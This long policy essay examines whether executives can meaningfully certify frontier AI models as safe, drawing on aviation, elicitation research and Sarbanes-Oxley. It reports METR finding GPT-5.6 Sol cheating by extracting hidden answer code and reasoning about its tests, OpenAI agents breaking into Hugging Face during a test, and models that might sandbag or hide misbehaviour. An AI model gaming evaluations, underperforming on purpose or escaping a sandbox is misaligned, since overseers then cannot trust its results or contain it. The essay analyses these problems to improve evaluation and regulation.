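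Aviation does set numerical limits on outcomes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a civil airliner's systems must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, but this figure excludes software faults. The British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on computers to fly, although *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics admitting that it could not fully verify the software. Aviation authorities instead require manufacturers to follow prescribed steps when they write and check the code. Aviation therefore does not certify a failure rate for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles Heron.

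Aircraft also have advantages that Amodei's rules could give AI models only in part. An airline can't redesign the wings after the regulator has approved them. A regulator could similarly approve only the version of Heron it tested and require new tests after every change, though developers who adjust their models and filters every few weeks would find this burdensome. An aircraft's specification also limits its speed, altitude and load, while Heron has no such limits unless the company restricts it to a few uses. There is also no theory that predicts how a model will behave in untested conditions, and no rule can supply one.

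Failure records are the advantage that AI developers could acquire soonest. The American regulator had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes to a control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the system. The investigations made the aircraft's next certification more reliable.

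Amodei's proposal would make companies report incidents, and METR wants something closer to an air accident investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for outside investigators, including which safeguards were active and whether a particular part of the training had encouraged the behaviour. Such records would give executives better grounds for certifying later models, but they would accumulate slowly because companies replace models within months, whereas an airliner may fly for 30 years.

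The tests Amodei wants to require can also be dangerous. About a month after his essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyberattack skills. A regulator that ordered such tests would have to inspect the sandbox as carefully as the model.

None of this defeats Amodei's proposal, because the government can block a dangerous model without being able to confirm that other models are safe. A single test in which Heron designs a working nerve agent would justify stopping the release, whereas 10,000 tests in which it does not would leave the chief executive with the 3/n limit and whatever else she knows. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft, and may then need stricter rules than those he proposes.

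## Abilities that testing has not brought out

Heron's 10,000 clean tests on nerve agents limit how often similar questions could succeed, but not how often untried kinds of question could. Early tests of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, suggested that it could exploit only 5% of a set of security flaws. When another team gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) to argue that tests can establish the least a model can do but not the most.

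### What a failed test shows

An elicitation method is any combination of prompts, tools, harness, computing time and extra training. Let E be the set of all such methods, including those nobody has invented yet, and let T be a dangerous task.

- "Heron can do T" means that at least one method in E gets Heron to do T.
- "Heron cannot do T" means that every method in E fails.

A single success proves that Heron can do T, but to prove that it cannot, testers would have to try every method in E, and they have time for perhaps 30. Running each of the 30 a thousand times would make the results for those methods more reliable, but it would not show whether an untried method would work.

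When testers fail to bring out an ability, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, though Barnett and Thiergart think it is not strong evidence on its own. That seems right for a model that nearly succeeds, or one that can do most of the steps separately, because it might pick up the missing step from instructions in a prompt. It seems too strong for a model that fails badly at easy versions of the task whatever the testers try.

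### Prompts and tools

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could cheaply improve an AI model's hacking ability. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. On average, it solved 58% of them at the first attempt. The researchers then tried five ways to improve its score: allowing more attempts, allowing longer attempts, having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, training it on its own successful solutions, and having it redesign its own workflow.

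The score rose by more than 40% relative to its starting value, using less than $36 of computing time and no help from a human expert. Rewriting the prompt contributed the most. Some of the gain came from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts worked. That is fair for an attacker who can keep retrying on their own copy of some software, but it would be misleading for one who faces a login page that locks after three wrong passwords.

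### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. The foundation published both figures on the day Astra launched, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

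The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap was almost as large when both harnesses used the maximum setting: Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7% run. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

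Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A safety certificate should rely on the higher score, because an attacker has no reason to choose the worse harness.

OpenAI had already come across this problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the model's low scores. It found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. After OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

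OpenAI looked for the fault because the low score was unwelcome. A low score on a nerve agent test is good news for a company that wants to release a model, so its staff have much less reason to suspect a fault in the test harness. A chief executive could correct for this by paying a second team for each dangerous ability it finds that the first team missed.

The harness affects some test results much more than others. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well models organise scattered information, found that changing the harness moved the average score by less than one point, while average scores differed by up to 27 points between models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same ranking on AI research tasks in every harness the researchers tried. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set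 of software repairs in one harness and 55.4% in another, and cites differences of nearly 48 points elsewhere.

A likely explanation is that *Beyond Final Scores* compared finished coding products, which already handle memory and tools well, while ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately bare. Testers who start with a good harness may have little left to gain, but they can't be sure theirs is good, because someone could still build a better one.

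### Computing time

A model that fails a task because it reaches its computing limit might succeed with a higher one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how this limit affects hacking tests. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could succeed as often at tasks that take about 14 hours. In one simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

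An ordinary criminal could afford these larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, reports that the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate on a small budget might reach 30% on a large one, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold.

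Testers can plot a model's score against its token budget and see whether the score is still rising when they stop. If it is, the last score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated networks, it stopped at 100 million tokens and expected the model would have done better with more.

A flat curve is more reassuring, but only about the method tested. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They deliberately used simple techniques, such as larger budgets and repeated submissions, and describe their results as a lower bound. A curve may also flatten because testers limited the number of steps.

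More computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacking attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and in AISI's hacking tests the models learned which had happened. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Heron's executive might therefore worry more about computing time when certifying a claim about cyberattacks than one about poisons. She would be rash to rely on this distinction for a model connected to a laboratory, where it could check its answers by experiment.

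### Further training

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what attackers might achieve by training them further. Its researchers first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. They then trained it on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

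The gains in biology were substantial. On a set of questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored higher than the human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Part of the improvement came from removing the refusals, so a test of the released model would have measured its willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

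In cybersecurity, the extra training barely improved the model's performance. Without hints, no version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Neither training on another model's solutions nor letting the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

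This failure is informative because skilled people with a strong motive to find the worst case tried several methods, and the model stayed far from success. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the worst case because their training sets were small and their harness was simple. The developers had also filtered dangerous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might put that material back.

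### Improvements after release

Users keep finding better ways to use a model after an executive has certified it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's own test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for the same model in a harness that let it write programs, search a log of its earlier moves and correct its plans. ARC Prize's harness gave the model no such tools, and the higher score is a software maker's claim about its own product, based on 25 games. Still, the Strands team did not retrain Opus 5, so anyone who could buy access to the model could have attempted the same thing.

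If Heron's certificate covers March to August, it has to cover harnesses that people build in July. The testers can't try those in February.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for the model to complete it half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

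METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper end is more than five working years). When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

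A single success proves an ability only if the testers know which ability the model used. A model that steals the answer to a programming task has shown some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, which is relevant to assessing it for cyberattacks, but it has not shown that it can write the program. An executive who cited only the 11.3-hour figure would be citing a real result but misleading readers who did not know about the other two.

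METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when the evaluator's own test fails, though it would miss a model that departed from the trend. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

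METR also saw substantial signs that the model was aware of its situation and reasoned about the test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, or deliberately do worse than it can. If Heron did this, all 10,000 of its failures could have the same cause, and the executive would learn nothing new from another 10,000 tests of the same kind.

A developer can try to train the model to do its best in tests. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where people can supply examples of success, such as known security flaws, but not for abilities nobody has seen yet. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was open enough for OpenAI to catch and report. It would be more worried by later models that showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record could therefore mean that the developer has solved the problem or that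 the model hides it better.

### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can set a warning level below the score at which experts think a model would become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that early safety frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly included such a "safety buffer", mainly so that the company would notice a developing ability before it became dangerous. The buffer can also allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

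Suppose Heron scores 40 out of 100 on a test of attacks on company networks, and experts judge that a model would be dangerous at 70. The company assumes that better elicitation could add at most 20 points, so it sets the warning level at 70 − 20 = 50. Heron is below that level and would reach only 60 even with the full 20 points, so the chief executive signs the certification.

In July a customer builds a new harness that raises Heron's score by 37 points, to 77. The gain is about as large as the difference between Astra's two headline results. The model has not changed since she certified it, and every figure in her test report is still correct.

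Let s be the measured score, g the largest gain that anyone will achieve through better elicitation, a the company's allowance and D the danger level. Heron stays below the danger level if

s + g < D

but the company can check only whether

s + a < D

Passing this check guarantees safety, even by the test's own standard, only if g is no larger than a. The testers have measured s, but nobody has measured g, because it depends on methods that nobody has tried. A gain of 30 would have been enough to make Heron unsafe by that standard.

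With an allowance of 37, the warning level would have been 33, and Heron would have failed. But a later harness might add 50. An allowance of 70 would put the warning level at zero and rule out every model, even one that got every task wrong.

The company could choose its allowance less arbitrarily by retesting its old models with the newest methods. If their scores rose by 5 to 15 points, an allowance of 20 would look sensible, at least until somebody invented a different kind of harness. Such gains can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by METR in which, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

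A further weakness of margins meant to warn about the next model is that they work only if a model shows some lesser ability before it acquires the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee of this. Both abilities could appear in the same round of training.

### Why benchmark points are not units of hazard

The 37-point gain in the example comes from puzzle games, and nobody has shown that it would carry over to a test of network attacks. If it did, Heron's score would depend on how the gain was applied. Adding 37 points would raise the score from 40 to 77, above the danger level. The better harness also multiplied Astra's score by about 1.6, and applying that factor would raise Heron's only to 64. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled on the public games, and the same factor would give Heron 115, which is more than the maximum score of 100.

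The score also depends on the formula the benchmark's designers chose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the one for ARC-AGI-3. A model's score on each level of a game is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 1.15. A model that needs as many actions as the human scores 1, and one that needs twice as many scores 0.25. Later levels count for more.

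Penalizing extra steps makes sense for measuring how efficiently a model learns, but it is a poor way to measure danger, because a model that takes twice as many steps to cause harm still causes it. A harness that only saved steps could quadruple the score on a level without letting the model do anything new.

A small rise in score can also matter more than a large one. If a test has ten questions, one for each step in making a nerve agent, a model that improves from two correct answers to eight may still be useless to a poisoner who can't work out the other two steps. If the model then learns to answer those as well, that 20-point rise adds more danger than the earlier 60-point rise. To justify a danger level of 70, Heron's experts would have to explain what an attacker could do with a model that scores 70 but not with one that scores 60.

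### Whether testers need only match attackers

A developer might object that it doesn't need to know everything Heron can do. Misuse requires a person who can get the ability out of the model, and most poisoners don't have machine learning engineers to help them. The testers could then replace E, the set of all elicitation methods, with the much smaller set available to plausible attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which requires elicitation effort to reflect the resources of the attackers it is meant to guard against. The assessment rated this requirement fairly well but criticized the framework for not specifying those resources.

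The objection is good, and Barnett and Thiergart accept it in principle for misuse. If a company keeps Heron's weights private, its testers can remove the refusals and train the model further, while a criminal has only a customer's account. A government with its own weapons scientists might have the resources to get more out of Heron than the testers did, but may find it easier to do the weapons work without Heron. That would change if Heron became better than the scientists, or much cheaper.

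These advantages mostly disappear when the weights are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing must then include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match at the time.

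That was a demanding test for August 2025, but the weights will still be available in 2027 to attackers with better methods. OpenAI's executive could truthfully have written that the company's best efforts had not brought gpt-oss to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but she would have needed much more evidence to write that nobody ever would. Heron's developer would be in the same position if a thief copied the model's private weights, so the argument from plausible attackers also depends on the developer's security.

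Attackers' methods improve even without access to a model's weights. Wei and colleagues obtained their gains with a few dollars' worth of computing and a model that largely taught itself, so even a test that assumes an attacker with no special skills should include these methods. Computing also gets cheaper, and a gang may be able to afford a run that only a large company could afford a year earlier. A developer that keeps its model private can repeat its tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results change. An executive who relies on such retesting should therefore put an early expiry date on her certificate and state who will do the retesting.

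The reply does not work for harm that a model does by itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out, so in this case test results should be compared with the model's real limit. The message board behind the Hugging Face break-in partly illustrates this, since nobody had planned it as a way to bring out more of the models' abilities.

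### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), proposes a rule for developers who argue that a model is safe because of its test results. They would have to publish the assumptions behind the argument and give reasons for each. The paper identifies three main assumptions for a model that already exists.

1. The developer has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
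2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real dangerous task.
3. The testers' elicitation was adequate.

They add seven assumptions for predictions about future models, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Outside experts would review the reasons. The developer would have to stop if the reasons were inadequate or the tests showed unacceptable danger. The developer could withhold details that might give attackers ideas.

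Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of these assumptions cannot be justified well at present. They do not know how anyone could justify the claim that elicitation was adequate for a model acting on its own. If regulators required the assumptions to hold with very high probability, the rule might amount to a ban on developing powerful models. Supporters of a ban may welcome that, but a legislature should understand this possible effect before adopting the rule.

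Companies could satisfy a weaker rule with paperwork alone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which proposes a similar duty to substantiate claims, warns that a completed checklist does not show that the evidence supports the claim. A company can easily write "our elicitation was adequate" on a form, so reviewers would need access to the model and the freedom to publish what they found. METR's evaluation of Sol partly met these conditions. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards and answers to a questionnaire about key claims, but kept a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

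Heron's chief executive could adopt the idea without waiting for a law. She could write her unstated assumption into the certificate: "We assume that no method available to customers before 31 August will raise this score by more than 20 points. We tried twelve harnesses, and the best raised it by nine." A hospital's security adviser might reply that twelve is too few, or that they all came from the same team. When the customer's new harness adds 37 points in July, everyone who relied on the certificate can see that one of its stated assumptions has failed.

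## Certifying that a process was followed

When the customer's new harness adds 37 points to Heron's score in July, the chief executive's stated assumption about elicitation fails. The sentence next to it in her certificate, "We tried twelve harnesses, and the best raised it by nine", remains true whatever anyone builds later. It is a small process certificate, because it states that the developer took certain steps.

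A careful executive can find out whether a process certificate is true before she signs it. The steps it describes have already happened, so she doesn't have to predict what users will do. The steps also leave records, such as test logs, version numbers and review minutes, which an outsider can compare with the certificate. Neither the executive nor the outsider needs a theory of how Heron's behaviour in tests relates to its behaviour in use.

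She can still get it wrong. Suppose she certifies that "before release, our staff ran on Heron every test that version 4 of our safety framework requires, and I have read the results". Three weeks before release, engineers retrained Heron to make it more polite, and nobody repeated the cyberattack tests. The staff remember running those tests, but they ran them on the model as it was before the retraining. If she asks for the log, she will see that the version number of the model they tested does not match that of the release.

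Staff have to make the records while they do the work, because a test file put together after an accident is likely to make the testing look more orderly than it was. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time, and without truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.

The wording of the certification also matters. "Outside testers spent 400 hours attacking the filters" is a fact about the past, but "Outside testers attacked the filters thoroughly" includes a judgment about how much testing is enough, and honest experts could disagree about that.

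### What executives sign about company accounts

The best-known certificate of this kind comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company sign a certification in each annual and quarterly report. They certify that:

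- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading;
- as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances in all material respects;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, have recently evaluated them, and have reported their conclusions;
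- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls;
- they have reported any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation.

This list mixes two kinds of claim. Reviewing the report, evaluating the controls and informing the auditors are steps in a process. "The accounts fairly present the company's finances" is a claim about the result, and it can be false even if the executives took every step, because a clever bookkeeper might deceive a company with excellent controls.

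Executives can make the claim about results because the accounts mostly describe a period that has ended, and because accountants have detailed standards for what counts as a fair presentation. Accountants often disagree about the parts that depend on the future, such as estimates of how many customers will fail to pay. A claim that Heron will do no serious harm is entirely about the future, and there are no such standards for judging it, so it isn't equivalent to the claim about the accounts.

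A closer equivalent would be "This report fairly presents what our tests found about Heron." The chief executive could certify that honestly, and her certification would have some value. She could not honestly sign it if the report left out run 137, in which Heron got into the control room of a simulated power grid, or if it gave only the most flattering of several estimates.

The clause about controls partly prevents executives from using the phrase "as far as they know" to excuse deliberate ignorance, since an executive who has arranged for bad news to reach her will find it harder to claim she didn't know. Adams, who signed without opening the file, could not truthfully have signed the first line of a section 302 certificate.

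A separate section of the Act makes it a crime to certify a report while knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification is willful. A signature does not prove what the signatory knew, and a jury may believe a chief executive who denies knowing. Prosecutors first used this section against a chief executive when they charged Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

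### What the signatures changed

In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top officers of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no clear stock market reaction, either to companies that certified or to those that missed the deadline. Investors may already have known which accounts to distrust, or they may have considered the certifications uninformative.

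In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the same order and found that their share prices rose unusually when they certified. Her explanation was that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's books, so they learned more from the signature. The sample is small, but AI developers are also hard to judge, because outsiders can see very little of what a developer knows about its models.

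Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, compared companies' accounts before and after the Act and found them more cautious afterwards. Companies recorded losses more promptly than gains and made less use of discretionary adjustments that raise reported profits.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that manipulation through accounting adjustments grew from 1987 until the Act and then fell. But companies increasingly changed their real business to hit profit targets, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. In a survey of 401 financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, which makes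 this finding plausible. An executive who cuts research to meet a target can still truthfully certify the accounts, although the cut may harm the company.

AI developers could respond similarly. If executives had to certify only the tests for biological weapons, a company might move staff to those tests from work on fraud or medical errors.

Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) studied 779 companies that disclosed material weaknesses in their controls in the three years after August 2002, and found that they tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker or growing fast. The duty to evaluate controls therefore gave investors useful information about problems. But Rice and Weber (2012) found that among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had disclosed those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Evaluating controls leaves a record, but deciding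 whether they are effective takes judgment, and many companies got it wrong or kept quiet about weaknesses.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a signature. The Act also created a regulator for auditors and required outside auditors to examine the controls of larger companies. It applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so researchers had few unaffected companies to compare them with. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seems to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement is weak. It is reasonable to expect that a similar law would lead AI developers to produce somewhat more careful reports, but the studies give no reason to expect that the signature alone would make models safer.

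### State laws and the European code

California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its main duties are in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, which requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, including their results and the part outsiders played. The section does not require any officer of the company to sign either document.

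*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, calls this a "very light-touch approach". The law sets no standard for how good a framework must be. To satisfy opponents, the legislature had also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general idea, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify their claims.

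SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The law makes an exception only if the company spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Of the three executives who certified models for hospitals, Baker would be protected because he had good evidence when he signed, even though a technician later proved him wrong. Adams sincerely believed her statement, but she certified the model without opening the file, which a court would probably not find reasonable. If her statement had been false, her company could have faced a penalty, though a perjury charge would probably have failed.

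A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception weakens this objection, and a company cannot stay silent in the reports the law requires. But it can still stop its staff from discussing risks in interviews and blog posts, where outsiders have often learned more than from official documents.

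New York has nearly the same rule, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the ban on false statements and its exception. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires slightly more detail about how the company handles risk, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, who answer the state's questions but do not vouch for the model. A new state office decides the form of the statement, so it might be able to require a signature without a new law.

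Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs promises to write a safety framework and, for its most capable models, to send the Commission's AI Office a report before release. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. This goes beyond certifying a process, because the company must defend a judgment about risk, but the judgment is the company's rather than an individual executive's. The Commission can enforce the AI Act's underlying duties from August 2026.

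### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have outsiders sign several documents. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an auditor to report on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results, so the person certifying the process would not be someone who carried it out.

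Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The lead partner would certify that the verifier's report was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the firm was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. After the developer described its response to any recommendations, the partner would sign a second document giving an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

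The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only inaccurate statements or false impressions that a developer knowingly conveys in the report it publishes with a new model. Adams' company would probably not have violated it, because she did not know anything was wrong.

The bill was still unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. An outline from 19 November would let states keep stronger laws, but Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will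 have to reintroduce it. OpenAI supports the independent audits, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The proposal closest to Sarbanes-Oxley came from a developer, Anthropic. Its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a company to name a corporate officer primarily responsible for its safety framework. The company would confirm before release that it had implemented the framework, and it would publicly certify that it had complied. The officer would not have to sign, though requiring a signature would be a small change. The proposal includes no outside audit, and it would give a company 30 days to correct a violation. That grace period seems fair for a late document but too generous for a false certificate that a hospital has already relied on.

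Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 relies on outside evaluators instead. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), these evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, regularly review each large developer and its models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the developer could pay its evaluators if this did not affect their independence. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg developers would have to test their models and publish the findings.

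The heads of six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 alongside President Trump. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. The executives promised that their companies would behave in certain ways, which is different from certifying that the companies had done so.

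| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Does a named person sign? | What they state | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | The company's framework, risk assessments and their results | State officials; no required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No; the company names contacts | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general |
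| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | The company joins as a whole | The framework, and why the risk of a model is acceptable | The EU's AI Office, with some outside evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill under revision | Yes, the outside auditor and verifier | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Proposal | No; the company names a responsible officer | Compliance with the company's own framework | Attorney general |
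| Anthropic's 2026 draft bill | Private draft | None reported | Test results, safety plans and reports on new models | Registered evaluators and the Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Yes, the heads of six companies | A promise of controls and outside audit | External auditors |

### True certificates about dangerous models

Critics can fairly object that a process certificate may be true even when the model is very dangerous. Suppose tests show that Heron can design a working nerve agent, and the company releases it anyway. The chief executive can still truthfully certify that her staff ran every test and that she read the results.

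The problem is worse if the company wrote the list of steps. Suppose version 4 of Heron's framework requires 500 simulated attacks on a power grid, and the team has completed only 50 by the week of the release. The company could delay the release, or it could adopt version 5, which requires only 50. It could then truthfully say "We ran every test that our framework requires," although Heron would be no safer. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but allows 30 days to do so, and customers may already be using the model by then.

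In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An officer who certified in January and again in March that Anthropic was following its policy would have used the same words about two quite different commitments.

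Anthropic made the change openly and may have had good reasons for it. If one developer stops while others carry on, the pause may do little for safety, and a developer that could never revise its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. But anyone relying on a certificate of compliance needs to know what has changed since the last one, so the signatory should list the changes as well as the version number.

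Lawmakers who write the steps themselves can also leave gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The requirement covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. If the bill had been law in July, an OpenAI executive might truthfully have certified that the company had reported every incident the law required, even if it had not reported the break-in.

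The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by having the Commerce Department set and update minimum requirements for frameworks. A company could still choose the easiest way to meet them, but it could not cut its tests below the minimum during a busy week.

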